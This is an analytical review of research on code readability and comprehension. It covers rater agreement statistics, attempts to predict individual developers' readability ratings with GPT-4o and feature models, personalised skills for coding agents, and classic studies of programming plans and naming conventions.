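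The company survey had only 30 snippets, so its ICC is imprecise. If no ratings were missing, the usual 95% interval around its average-rater ICC of 0.78 would run from about 0.64 to 0.88, which corresponds to roughly 0.15 to 0.42 for a single rater. Some ratings were missing, which Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. This also affects the conversion to a single-rater ICC, which would be 0.31 if a typical snippet had eight ratings instead of ten.

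The surveys also used different scales. A yes-or-no answer loses information, because someone who finds a snippet barely readable and someone who finds it excellent both answer "readable". Suppose two programmers' impressions of code follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.26, and each programmer answers "readable" for the 70% of snippets they find most readable. Their answers would then have a correlation of about 0.16. The yes-or-no question could therefore produce nearly the whole gap between the surveys, even if strangers agreed as well as colleagues.

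Agreement also looks better when the snippets vary more in readability. If the variance in readability had been twice as high among the large survey's snippets, and the raters no more consistent, agreement would have been 0.25 instead of 0.14. The interviews had used 30 snippets in ten sets of three, and Sergeyuk and colleagues composed the sets to cover every mixture of "readable", "unreadable" and undecided according to the older models. If the company survey reused those 30, its raters may have seen more varied code than the raters in the large survey.

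Finally, alpha counts differences in raters' strictness as disagreement, while some forms of the ICC ignore them. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports both statistics for one set of reviewers' scores. The ICC was 0.888, much higher than alpha. The paper attributes the gap to some reviewers consistently scoring higher than others, but the 0.888 is also for the average of several reviewers, which raises the ICC. Strictness matters even more in the large survey because each snippet had a different set of raters.

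If 0.78 is a single-rater correlation, the colleagues would agree more than developers at large, because the yes-or-no question would reduce it only to about 0.56, still far above 0.14. But that would not establish that the codebase caused the agreement. People at one company also use the same tools, and the company may hire people who already think alike. JetBrains makes the editors that many Java programmers work in, so its developers may also have thought more about code style than most.

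The results for the separate aspects also don't fit the codebase explanation very well. A shared codebase should increase agreement most on familiar patterns and naming, since colleagues have seen the same patterns and follow the same naming habits, but the ten developers agreed less on these aspects. They agreed well on structure, nesting and a clear goal, which are closer to what any textbook recommends. Their shared knowledge of JetBrains code may have been of little use because the snippets were solutions to puzzles and had nothing to do with that code. But then it is also unclear how the shared codebase could have produced the agreement.

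### An experiment that would settle it

In the surveys, colleagues and strangers did different tasks. A better test would recruit, say, ten teams of six developers from ten companies and have all 60 rate the same snippets on the same five-point scale. Researchers could then compare agreement between teammates with agreement between people from different teams. Both kinds of pairs would come from the same 60 people, so the scale, the statistic and the snippets could not explain a difference. The teams should have a similar mix of experience, because agreement seems to rise with experience.

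If the correlation were 0.26 within teams and 0.25 between them, the codebase would hardly matter, and most of the disagreement would be personal taste or noise. If it were 0.45 within teams and still 0.25 between them, about a fifth of the variation would be common to a team but not to developers in general. Having everyone rate the snippets again a week later would separate personal taste from noise.

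Half of the snippets should come from the teams' own projects, with an equal number from each. If familiarity with a codebase shapes judgment, a team should agree more about code that resembles its own. Researchers could also test new employees in their first week and again after a year, to find out whether companies create agreement or hire people who already agree.

For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) hired 73 software engineers online to compare pairs of Python solutions to the same problem. Three engineers rated each of 2,944 pairs on a six-point scale, from a strong preference for one solution to a strong preference for the other. For the 442 pairs that differed in readability, two raters were 1.49 points apart on average, compared with 1.94 points for ratings spread evenly at random over the scale. For pairs that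 differed in the amount of commenting, the gap was 1.93 points, so the engineers agreed on comments no better than random ratings would.

Mokhova et al. deliberately reported no agreement coefficient because they considered the preferences subjective, with no correct answer. They did not describe any of their raters as colleagues. In a separate survey, however, 25 engineers confirmed that company and project requirements influence such preferences.

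*Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025) had nine developers of varied backgrounds rate 20 code samples each, in an original and three AI-revised versions. The best model's versions had an average readability score of 1.18 with a standard deviation of 0.50, which the paper cites as a sign of strong agreement. But raters who all score every sample between 1 and 2 can still disagree completely about which samples are better.

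Existing data may answer part of the question without new raters. The large survey's 390 programmers rated the 12 aspects on a five-point scale, as the JetBrains developers did, and the researchers published their material as *The code and data for paper "Reassessing Java Code Readability Models"* (2024). Once the researchers state which form of ICC they used, anyone could calculate it for naming, nesting or familiar patterns among the strangers and compare it with the colleagues' figures. The scale and the statistic would then match, though the snippets would still differ in number and perhaps in variety.

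## Predicting one developer's readability ratings

Vitale and colleagues tested whether a program could predict how a particular person would rate the readability of code. They used the ratings of Buse and Weimer's 100 short snippets and of Scalabrino's 200 methods. Nearly all the raters were students, although Vitale and colleagues call them developers. They relabeled ratings of 1 and 2 as "unreadable", 3 as "neutral", and 4 and 5 as "readable". The program had to predict each person's labels without training on that person's ratings.

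### How far a perfect general model gets

Vitale and colleagues first calculated how well a model could do if it always predicted each snippet's majority label. They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "unreadable" labels that the developer agrees with, and recall is the share of the snippets the developer labels "unreadable" that the model also labels that way.

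*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Suppose the model labels ten snippets unreadable, and the developer considers 20 unreadable, including five of those ten. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.33. Vitale and colleagues calculated F1 for each label, then averaged across labels and developers.

The perfect general model averaged 0.53 on the methods and 0.39 on the short snippets. Picking labels at random would average about 0.3, so for the short snippets, knowing exactly what the majority thinks is only a little better than guessing.

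Part of the shortfall comes from some raters being stricter than others, which would do no harm in a reward. If Ana and Ben rank snippets A and B in the same order but Ben is stricter, Ana's 3 for B would count as "neutral" and Ben's 2 as "unreadable", so no single label for B can match both.

Predicting the majority label also doesn't always give a general model the highest possible F1. The majority label was "neutral" for only nine of the 100 short snippets, so the perfect general model scored an F1 of 0.18 on that label. GPT-4o, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 0.39 on it by calling most snippets neutral.

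### Three examples from one developer

Vitale and colleagues assumed that developers would rate only a few snippets before using a tool, so they put three of the target developer's ratings in GPT-4o's prompt and asked it to label a new snippet as that developer would. They chose the examples in three ways: the snippets that other raters disagreed about most, the most disputed snippet under each of the developer's three labels, and random snippets. A real tool could not choose one example per label, because it would have to know the developer's ratings before choosing which snippets to ask about.

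The rival was Scalabrino's 104-feature model, which they retrained for each developer on the majority labels of the other raters.

| Average F1 on individual developers | 200 methods | 100 short snippets |
|---|---|---|
| **All snippets** | | |
| Perfect general model | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 104-feature model | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o without examples | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| **Snippets that never served as examples** | | |
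| 104-feature model | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, three most disputed snippets | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o, one disputed snippet per label | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o, three random snippets | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The personalised model did no better than the general one, and it was worse on the label Vitale and colleagues consider most useful in practice. With the most disputed examples, 57% of GPT-4o's "unreadable" labels on the short snippets were right, but it found only 19% of the snippets the developer considered unreadable. The feature-based model's figures were 47% and 54%.

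The small gaps between the averages mean little. The feature-based model's score on the short snippets rose from 0.30 to 0.37 only because the second test left out some snippets, and that change is larger than any gap between the two models in the lower half of the table.

The comparison also changes two things at once. The feature-based model had learned from the other raters what people in this group call readable, while GPT-4o had seen none of their ratings. Three examples seem to have helped GPT-4o, but another student's examples might have helped as much by showing how the group uses the three labels. Giving GPT-4o three ratings from a different student would have tested this. Vitale and colleagues suggest training a language model on everyone's ratings before adding one person's examples.

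### Contradictions, taste and noise

Vitale and colleagues blame the data because they could not explain the ratings of 32% of the short-snippet pairs and 23% of the method pairs. Two of them judged each pair separately, and a third decided when they disagreed, which happened for 6% of the snippet pairs and 15% of the method pairs. They counted a pair as explained if they could think of any rational reason for its ratings, even one they didn't share, such as a preference for less descriptive names.

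Vitale and colleagues give an example of a contradiction in the developer's ratings. The developer rated a method from the testing tool JUnit neutral and a fragment that compares two records readable. Vitale and colleagues thought the two were too similar to explain the different ratings. But the JUnit method has names like "fExpected" and a three-part condition, and the other fragment has neither, so a reader who dislikes such names would have a good reason to rate the method lower.

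The check can also miss noise. Two snippets nearly always differ in something, so the judges can find a difference that would explain a careless pair of ratings and pass it. The 32% could therefore be too high or too low. It is also a share of pairs, while the paper's abstract describes up to a third of the evaluations as self-contradictory. If careless ratings occur at random and a pair fails whenever either rating is careless, 32% of the pairs would fail when only 18% of the ratings were careless.

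Having students rate the same code twice would measure the noise directly. The ratings of two of Buse and Weimer's students correlate at about 0.31, which is the share of the variation that all the students have in common. If one student's ratings correlated at 0.60 with their own ratings a week later, the extra 0.29 would be stable personal taste. The square root of each correlation is the highest correlation a model could reach with a student's ratings, because even a perfect model cannot predict noise.

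| Correlation between a student's two sets of ratings | Stable taste | Noise | Best general model | Best personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 9% | 60% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 29% | 40% | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 0.79 | 48% | 21% | 0.56 | 0.89 |

The last two columns are correlations with one student's ratings. In the top row, a personal model is hardly worth building, while in the bottom row, a general model misses most of what could be predicted. The existing ratings are compatible with either row.

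How much ratings depend on who is judging varies with the kind of judgment. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people's scores for ambiguous photographs had a correlation of 0.79 with their own earlier scores and 0.67 with other people's. Stable differences between people therefore account for only about 12% of the variation, far less than personal taste did for the abstract paintings in Leder and colleagues' study.

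Noise in the ratings may also have led to a poor choice of examples. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) had two people score how subjective some texts were, then score them again later. The more they had disagreed about a text at first, the more they changed their scores. Their second scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than either person's correlation with their own first scores. If code ratings behave similarly, a single rating is least reliable as a guide to a developer's taste when the snippet is one of the most disputed.

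### Telling the explanations apart

Readers may not differ in any stable way, in which case personal data would not help predict their ratings. Repeat ratings would test this, and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has a good design for collecting them. Its raters saw some pairs of texts again after a substantial delay, in reverse order. A few pairs consisted of two identical texts, which caught careless raters. Ratings on a five-point scale changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average between the two viewings, depending on the question.

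Such checks are rare. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported one. They also take time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that raters may become careless when tired.

Alternatively, readers may differ, but three examples may be too few to show how. The JetBrains interviews found 12 aspects of readability, and three ratings can't show what someone thinks about all of them. To test this, researchers could have a model predict one student's ratings from three, ten, 30 and then 90 of that student's other ratings, and then from the same numbers of another student's ratings. If the student's own ratings help more, and the advantage grows with their number, the student has a stable taste.

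The existing data are enough to predict one developer's ratings, because each of Buse and Weimer's students rated 100 snippets. If a student dislikes comments, that will show in dozens of ratings, while the noise averages out. Mokhova and colleagues have similar data from professionals. Twenty-seven of their engineers each compared about 176 pairs of solutions, though only a small share of the pairs differ in readability.

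A third possibility is that developers differ in stable ways, but their ratings record this poorly. A developer may find some code easier to read every time, but use the five-point scale carelessly. Vitale and colleagues recommend measuring reading time instead, although this would measure understanding more than opinion, and reading times are also noisy. A direct test would have the same developers rate code, choose between two versions of it and edit it, then repeat all three tasks. If their choices or edits are consistent and their ratings aren't, the ratings are a poor record of their preferences.

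### More data and newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, and three examples is very little data. Later studies have used newer models and much more data from each person, but they measure what developers write, request or correct rather than which code they find readable. Personal data has helped some developers, but data pooled from many people has usually helped as much or more.

A newer model isn't necessarily better at judging readability either. Mokhova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the same pairs as their engineers. Its ratings were spread over the scale much like theirs, but a model can give each rating as often as people do without agreeing with them about particular code. On the readability pairs, its ratings differed from the engineers' average by 1.56 points, while two engineers differed from each other by only 1.49 points.

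People differ in the code they write. *Style2Code* (2025) cites research in which language models identified who wrote a piece of code after seeing few examples or none. In *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (2025), Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota tested how much a code completion model improves when trained further on one developer's code. They studied 136 developers at Apache and Spring, training some versions of the model on a developer's own earlier code and others on the whole organisation's code. They then hid parts of each developer's most recent code and counted how often a model filled in exactly the same text.

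For most of the Apache developers, training a model on their own code changed the share of exact matches by less than five percentage points, but for one it raised the share from 23.6% to 65.8%. Training on the organisation's code raised that developer's share to 75.8%. With the smallest model, training on the organisation's code brought a statistically significant improvement for 64% of the 136 developers. Giagnorio and colleagues attribute the advantage of the organisation's code to the amount of data, since most developers had written only a few thousand usable examples. An exact match also depends on knowing the project's names and functions, so these gains only partly reflect style.

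Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, ran the control that Vitale and colleagues had left out. They studied coding agents, AI systems that edit a project's files and run its tests on their own. A language model used records of 13 developers' work with such agents to write a "skill" for each developer, a file of instructions that the agent reads before it starts. The model kept an instruction only if remarks from at least two sessions supported it.

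The agent then redid 42 sessions that the skill's author had not seen. A second language model played the developer, and a third scored the finished work out of 100. Huang and colleagues repeated all of this with five different splits of the data.

| Instructions given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.27 |
| The developer's own skill | 67.64 |
| Another developer's skill | 67.75 |
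| One skill from all developers' sessions | 68.38 |

The agent did no better with the developer's own skill than with a stranger's, and only the pooled skill was significantly better than no instructions. Newer models did not clearly change this. When GPT-6 Astra both wrote the skills and did the work, the personal skill added 0.96 points, which was not significant.

Two doctoral students compared 91 of the personal skills' statements about the developers with the records, and each found more than 85% at least weakly supported. So a skill can evidently describe a developer accurately without improving the work done for them.

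Personal skills did much better on the 12 tasks for which the developer had at least six related earlier sessions. On those tasks, the agent scored 8.9 points higher with the developer's own skill than with a stranger's, and 5.7 points higher than with the pooled skill. This fits the idea that three examples were too few, but 12 tasks from one split of the data are weak evidence, and the related sessions may have taught the model about the task as well as the person. The score also measures whether the agent completed the task, so the agent could write code that its developer finds much easier to read without scoring higher.

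Corrections are a more direct signal than ratings, because the developer states what should change. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections from real sessions with coding agents and built 19 new tasks with 29 checks of whether an agent follows them. The corrections concern file cleanup, the order of work and style, among other things. Across six models, agents that were not given the corrections passed 31.6% of the checks. Agents given all the corrections as written rules passed 55.0%, and 70.1% when a program also checked their work against the rules.

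A model can therefore have an accurate description of what someone wants and still fail to follow it nearly half the time. This may partly explain GPT-4o's failure with three examples, so that failure is weak evidence that the developers had no stable taste. Zhou and colleagues then tested a full system that learns rules from corrections, and it violated fewer preferences than the competing systems in all six comparisons. But the corrections came from simulated users with fixed profiles, so the preferences were stable by design.

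## Expert readers and code that breaks convention

Some of the stable differences between readers may come from training. Programmers learn the usual ways of counting, adding up and checking input, and code that follows these habits should be easier for them to understand. In the early 1980s Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich tested this idea with Pascal programs. They measured how well people understood the code rather than asking how readable it was.

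### Plans and rules of discourse

Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), proposed that expert programmers know both programming plans and rules of discourse. Programming plans are generic program fragments for common purposes. The plan for a running total, for example, sets a variable to zero, then repeatedly reads a number and adds it to the variable. Rules of discourse are the conventions for combining plans into a program.

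The idea of a plan comes from research on how people read stories. Someone who knows what usually happens in a restaurant can follow a story that never mentions the waiter. Davies (1992), in *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming*, compares plans to this kind of knowledge. A programmer who knows the running-total plan can predict some of a program's lines before reading them.

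Davies quotes several rules of discourse from the 1984 paper. A variable's name should reflect its function, and a program should not test for a condition that can never be true or include statements it will not use. Programmers should use IF for an action that happens once and WHILE for one that may repeat. One of the test programs breaks the first rule by storing the alphabetically last letter it has read in a variable called "LeastLetter". Another uses WHILE to reduce a prison sentence to the legal maximum. The program works because the condition is false after one pass, but WHILE leads the reader to expect repetition.

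### Two programs that compute an average

Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, published a pair of programs that shows the method well. Both programs read numbers until the user types 99999, and then print the average of the earlier numbers. Slightly simplified, and without the declarations at the top, they are:

```
Program Alpha                    Program Beta

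Sum := 0;                        Sum := -99999;
[missing line]                   [missing line]
REPEAT                           REPEAT
  Readln(Num);                     Readln(Num);
  IF Num <> 99999 THEN             Sum := Sum + Num;
  BEGIN                            Count := Count + 1;
    Sum := Sum + Num;            UNTIL Num = 99999;
    Count := Count + 1;          Average := Sum / Count;
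  END;                           Writeln(Average);
UNTIL Num = 99999;
Average := Sum / Count;
Writeln(Average);
```

The readers were students who had finished at least two semesters of programming. Half saw Alpha and half saw Beta, and each had to write the missing line. Nobody told them what the program was for.

In Alpha the missing line is "Count := 0", the usual way to start a counter. The IF statement keeps the final 99999 out of the total and the count. Beta has no such check, so it includes the 99999 in both. To cancel this, its total starts at −99999 and its count must start at −1. If the user types 4, 6 and 99999, Beta's total ends at 10, its count at 2 and the average is 5. A reader who assumes counters start at 0 would get an average of 3.33.

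Of the 47 students who saw Alpha, 37 wrote the correct line. Only three of the 44 who saw Beta did. Those three averaged four minutes, compared with 2.3 minutes for the students who got Alpha right and 2.4 for those who got Beta wrong.

Beta has fewer lines, less nesting and a lower Halstead volume than Alpha, so it should be the easier program by the usual measures of complexity. Davies describes a similar test in which Soloway, Ehrlich and Black compared three versions of one program. Two of the versions broke rules of discourse, but all three had the same Halstead volume.

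Convention explains only part of the gap between Alpha and Beta. Beta depends on a trick that anyone would need extra reasoning to work out, whatever their habits. The task also favors Alpha, because a student could write "Count := 0" out of habit without understanding the rest of the program. Some of the 72-point difference therefore reflects how easy the line was to guess.

### Experts lose their advantage

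Comparing experts with novices helps to separate the effect of convention from plain difficulty. A program that is simply harder should be harder for both groups, but if experts rely on conventions, breaking them should hurt experts more. In the 1984 experiment, novices and advanced programmers filled in missing lines in conventional and unconventional versions of several programs. According to Davies's account, the advanced programmers were right 61% of the time and the novices 48%. The advanced programmers' lead came from the conventional versions, and they did no better than the novices on the unconventional ones.

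In a second experiment, Soloway and Ehrlich showed programs to experts only, three times each, and had them write down as much as they could remember after each viewing. Each program had two versions, which differed in just two lines. The experts recalled those lines more often, and earlier, when the lines fitted a plan.

These results agree with the theory, but experts and novices would also score alike on a program so hard that almost everyone fails, and only 7% of readers completed Beta. The comparison is more convincing for programs that a fair number of readers can complete.

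An earlier experiment avoids part of this problem. *Tacit Programming Knowledge* (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1982) used a program that prints ten square roots, with the line that sets the number N left out. The next line made N positive if it was negative, which is only useful if N can be negative, so N should come from the user. A second version also set N to 0 before the loop. Programmers usually initialize a variable the same way they later update it, so this suggests that the program calculates N itself.

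Novices who saw the version with the conflicting clue were significantly less likely to have the program read N from the user than those who saw the plain version. More advanced programmers did so about equally often in both versions, so the clue did not change their answers, but it slowed them down. They were faster than the novices on the plain version and significantly slower on the one with the conflict, while the novices took about the same time on both.

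Experts may therefore still understand unconventional code, but they need time to notice and resolve the conflict. A code reviewer in a hurry may not take that time.

### Objections to plans

Davies objects that the theory attributes expertise to having plans and then measures expertise only by plans. Soloway and Ehrlich had no independent measure of how expert their participants were. In the 1983 study, participants with as little as two semesters of programming counted as "advanced".

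The theory also treats plans as independent of the programming language, but Soloway's group tested them only in Pascal and closely related languages. Gilmore and Green, whose work Davies reviews, had programmers look for faults in code with the plans highlighted in color. The highlighting considerably helped Pascal programmers but not Basic programmers, who seemed to rely more on the order in which the program runs. Gilmore and Green think that Pascal's notation makes the role of each statement easier to see. If so, plans depend partly on the language a programmer learned.

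Teaching also appears to matter. Davies found that programmers' ability to pick out plans in a program depended largely on whether they had experience of program design. Gilmore and Green compare programming to chess, in which the patterns of attack and defence come from the game itself, however it is taught. If plans were part of the problem in the same way, different teaching should not produce different experts, but Davies's finding suggests that it does.

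Pennington, another critic, asked programmers about different aspects of a program they had just studied. They made fewer errors about the order of execution than about the program's purpose or data flow. Recognising one line also made them quicker to recognise another, especially when the two lines shared a control structure rather than a plan. After they had modified the program, however, purpose and data flow dominated. A reader's understanding of code therefore depends on the task as well as on stored plans, which may partly explain why one person's ratings of the same code vary.

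### Davies's experiment on broken rules

Davies compared three groups of 15 programmers. The novices had about two months' experience of Pascal, and the intermediate group had finished a nine-month course. The experts taught Pascal or programmed in industry, and had used the language regularly for over two years. Each person saw programs with a gap and ranked three fragments that could fill it, from best to worst. One fragment followed a plan or a rule of discourse, and the other two broke it.

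Novices had no preference for the fragments that followed a plan. Intermediates and experts mostly ranked those fragments first, though the intermediates were slower than the experts. For the rules of discourse, the experts ranked the conventional fragment first more often than either of the other groups did, and they decided faster. The intermediates were not significantly faster than the novices. Davies reports in the statistical results that the intermediates preferred conventional fragments to the violations, but writes in the discussion that they had no particular preference.

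Programmers seem to learn plans within about a year, while rules of discourse take longer. This would help explain why agreement about readability rises with experience in both the student ratings and the large JetBrains survey. But some of Davies's unconventional fragments also contained bugs. One turned positive numbers negative just before the program took their square root, so a reader could reject it without caring about convention. Part of the difference between novices and experts is therefore the ability to spot errors.

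Davies also reviews a study by Cooke and Schvaneveldt that is relevant to whether experts come to think alike. Four groups, ranging from people who had never programmed to advanced programmers, rated how closely 16 programming concepts were related. The non-programmers agreed with each other well, apparently because they went by the everyday meanings of the words. Novices agreed less, and agreement rose again towards the advanced group. Cooke and Schvaneveldt suggest that differences between textbooks and teachers matter at first, but matter less once programmers have learned the concepts well.

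If experts' ideas of readable code converge in the same way, a single readability score could serve them all. But the study was about the meaning of concepts such as those in an introductory textbook, and experts could agree completely on what a loop is and still have different habits for writing one.

### When training differs

The Pascal experiments compared people with different amounts of the same kind of training. To show that code can be clear to one expert and misleading to another, researchers need to compare experts who have learned different conventions. Multi-word names offer a simple test, because some programmers learn to write them in camelCase ("listActiveUsers") and others with underscores ("list_active_users").

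Binkley, Davis and colleagues (2009), in *To CamelCase or Under_score*, tested 135 programmers and non-programmers. CamelCase led to higher accuracy regardless of training, but people trained in camelCase recognised names in that style faster than names with underscores. Sharif and Maletic (2010), in *An Eye Tracking Study on camelCase and under_score Identifier Styles*, repeated the test with programmers who had mostly learned to use underscores. They recognised names with underscores faster, and accuracy did not differ between the styles.

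The speed advantage reversed when the training differed, as the relative view predicts. The two studies had different participants and equipment, so they are weaker evidence than one experiment with both kinds of programmer would be. Recognising a name is also a much smaller task than understanding a program.

Other habits may come from outside programming. A standard Pascal loop for adding up numbers reads the first number before the loop starts, then on each pass processes a number and reads the next. In everyday life, people get a thing before they use it. Davies describes an experiment in which Soloway, Bonar and Ehrlich offered programmers a version of Pascal whose loop could read a number, test it and then process it. The programmers wrote correct programs more often with this loop than with the standard one. If readers share this preference, part of what makes a loop clear is common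 to everyone, and Pascal's convention conflicts with it.

### Experience in another language

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, tested how well experience in one programming language carries over to another. They asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions for given inputs. Each student answered 12 questions in a supervised room, with paper but no other aids. Some functions were unchanged except for a neutral function name. In others, software had replaced the names with meaningless or misleading ones, scrambled the order of execution, or done both.

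The table shows the share of correct answers by how much experience the students said they had.

| Experience | Python experience, Python code | JavaScript experience, JavaScript code | Python experience, JavaScript code | JavaScript experience, Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 25.0% | 29.8% | 46.9% |
| Up to a year | 50.8% | 26.8% | 27.0% | 45.7% |
| More than a year | 52.2% | 30.3% | 24.4% | 45.5% |

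The effect of experience is statistically significant only in the first column. Nearly all of the gain came in the first year. Experience in one language did not help students with the other, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that it may even interfere, because habits from Python lead to mistakes in JavaScript.

The evidence for interference is weak. Students with the most Python experience scored 5.4 percentage points lower on JavaScript than students with none, but each score comes from only about 85 or 90 answers, so the standard error of the difference is about seven points. Nguyen and colleagues also report that the Python experts' accuracy was 53.3% lower than the novices', but that figure matches the drop from the experts' own 52.2% on Python to their 24.4% on JavaScript. That drop is partly because the JavaScript questions were harder for nearly everyone.

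Students who did well in one language tended to do well in the other (correlation 0.44). So some ability to trace code carries over between languages, even though years of practice in a particular language did not.

The altered code gives a modern version of the 1984 comparison. More experienced students were more accurate than less experienced ones on the original JavaScript, and this lead shrank or vanished when the names or the order of execution changed. But in Python, experience helped most when the names were misleading. Experienced readers may notice that a name does not fit what the code does, as the advanced programmers noticed the conflict in the square-root program. Correct answers also took longer than wrong ones when the names were misleading.

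Readers did not always understand the original code best. In JavaScript, accuracy fell from 43.3% on the original functions to 15.9% on those with both changes, but in Python it rose from 37.5% on the originals to 52.5% on those with meaningless names. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original names led readers to guess instead of following the code. The rise could also be chance, as one group had 64 answers and the other 59.

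### What novices and experts both understood

In *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) tested 20 students who had just finished a first Pascal course and 20 professionals with a median of seven years' experience. Both groups studied the same 135-line program for 15 minutes, then answered questions from memory. The program had descriptive names and normal indentation, but no comments.

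| Question | Highest possible score | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the main goals of the program | 7 | 6.15 | 5.50 |
| Label very simple fragments, such as adding 1 to a counter | 4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Say where standard parts, such as declarations, are | 10 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| Label more complex fragments, such as a sort or a search | 4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Describe the goals of two particular procedures | 7 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
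| Match data that has different names in different procedures | 7 | 3.55 | 1.43 |

The groups did not differ significantly on the first three questions but differed clearly on the last three. The largest gap was in labelling complex fragments. From the reported statistics, it was about 2.4 standard deviations, which is unusually large. The theory of plans also predicts the greatest difference there, since the professionals had seen many searches and sorts before.

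Fix and colleagues expected both groups to work out the program's overall goals, partly because descriptive names reveal them. But they did not test a version with poor names, so their experiment cannot show how much the names helped. Readers can also rely on names too much. Fix and colleagues cite Pennington's finding that some less skilled professionals guessed at a program's purpose from clues such as variable names and never checked the guesses against the code.

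Plain, conventional features seem the most likely to help all readers. Across both groups in the 1984 experiment, readers completed conventional programs correctly more often than unconventional ones. Experts gained most from the conventions, and nothing in Davies's account suggests that conventional code was harder for novices. Rewarding conventional code would therefore rarely require choosing between novices and experts. It is harder to choose between experts who have learned different conventions, as with the two naming styles. Researchers also tested experience as a predictor in a study of 121 code metrics, but experience alone does not reveal which conventions a reader has learned. Some conventions are specific to one project, so even an expert in the language has to learn them.

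## Measured understanding: 121 code metrics and the knowledge of the reader

Two readers with ten years of experience each can know very different things. This became a problem when Simone Scalabrino's group, which built the 104-feature readability model, tried to predict what readers had understood instead of how they rated the code. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2017), by Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, tested 121 possible predictors on 46 people. The extended 2019 version has 63 people, 50 of them students and 13 professional developers.

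### How the studies measured understanding

Scalabrino and his co-authors chose 50 Java methods of 30 to 70 lines from ten open-source projects, so that the methods differed as much as possible on the metrics. Each participant received eight of them at random and could look at the surrounding code or search the web, as they would at work. For each method, participants clicked either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". Those who claimed to understand it then answered three questions with the code hidden: what a name in the code meant, what a call to another part of the project did, and why the method used some outside component.

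Not everyone finished, so the 2017 study collected 324 evaluations and the extended one 444. Each evaluation records the reader's claim, the time before the click and the share of correct answers, which is zero for readers who gave up. A further measure combines the last two:

*timed understanding = share of correct answers × (1 − time / longest time)*

A reader who gets two of the three answers right after a quarter of the longest time scores 0.67 × 0.75, or 0.50.

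Of the 121 metrics, 105 describe the code, including the features of the readability models trained on ratings. Another 11 describe the documentation. The remaining five are labelled "developer-related", but three of them count how often open-source projects use the libraries that appear in the method. Only the other two, years of programming and years of Java, describe the reader.

### Weak correlations everywhere

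Both studies use Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the extended study, Scalabrino and colleagues dropped near-duplicate metrics, which left 73, and 51 of these did not reach a correlation of 0.1 with any measure of understanding. The strongest correlations were only 0.16 in size, and one had an unexpected sign, with readers answering fewer questions correctly when a method's wording was more coherent. Scalabrino and colleagues concluded that none of the 121 metrics captures how understandable code is.

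Experience correlated with understanding little better than the code metrics did. In 2017, more experienced participants took slightly longer before claiming to understand a method (a tau of about 0.15), and experience had no correlation with timed understanding. In the larger group, the correlation with time disappeared, and Java experience had a tau of 0.13 with both the claim to understand and the share of correct answers.

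The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well any metric of the code could have done. From the counts of correct answers that De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025) give in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, the share of correct answers had a variance of about 0.14 across all evaluations. Scalabrino and colleagues report an average variance of 0.13 among people who read the same method, and 0.12 among the methods that one person read. Subtracting gives this split:

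| Source of the variation in correct answers | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The method | 0.01 | 7% |
| The reader's overall success | 0.02 | 14% |
| The combination of reader and method, plus noise | 0.11 | 79% |

The inputs have only two decimals, so the 7% could be anything from about 4% to 11%. At 7%, a metric that captured the differences between methods perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.27 with individual results. The 121 metrics failed partly because so little of the variation was between methods. In Buse and Weimer's ratings, by contrast, the students shared about 31% of the variation, although three questions are probably a noisier measure than a rating.

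Scalabrino and colleagues conclude from their figures that understanding depends slightly more on the developer than on the code. The split suggests that most of it depends on neither alone. Each person read each method only once, so these data cannot separate the reader's knowledge of a particular subject from noise.

### Four clear lines and an unknown library

Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of how such knowledge matters. Four lines of Android code create a client for web requests, fetch the cookies stored for an address, write them to a log and attach them to the next request. The lines are short and the names are good, so every readability model would score them highly. But the call that fetches the cookies belongs to an API, the set of functions that a library offers to programmers, and the four lines don't show whether that call can return nothing, stop the program with an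 error or change something elsewhere. An Android developer may already know, while a Java developer with no Android experience has to look it up.

Code that scores poorly for readability can also be easy to understand. One method from Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, builds the "OK" and "Cancel" buttons of a settings window. The group's readability model gave it 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but everyone who read it claimed to understand it, and their timed understanding averaged 0.72. Most programmers have seen many such windows, which may be why these readers could follow the untidy code.

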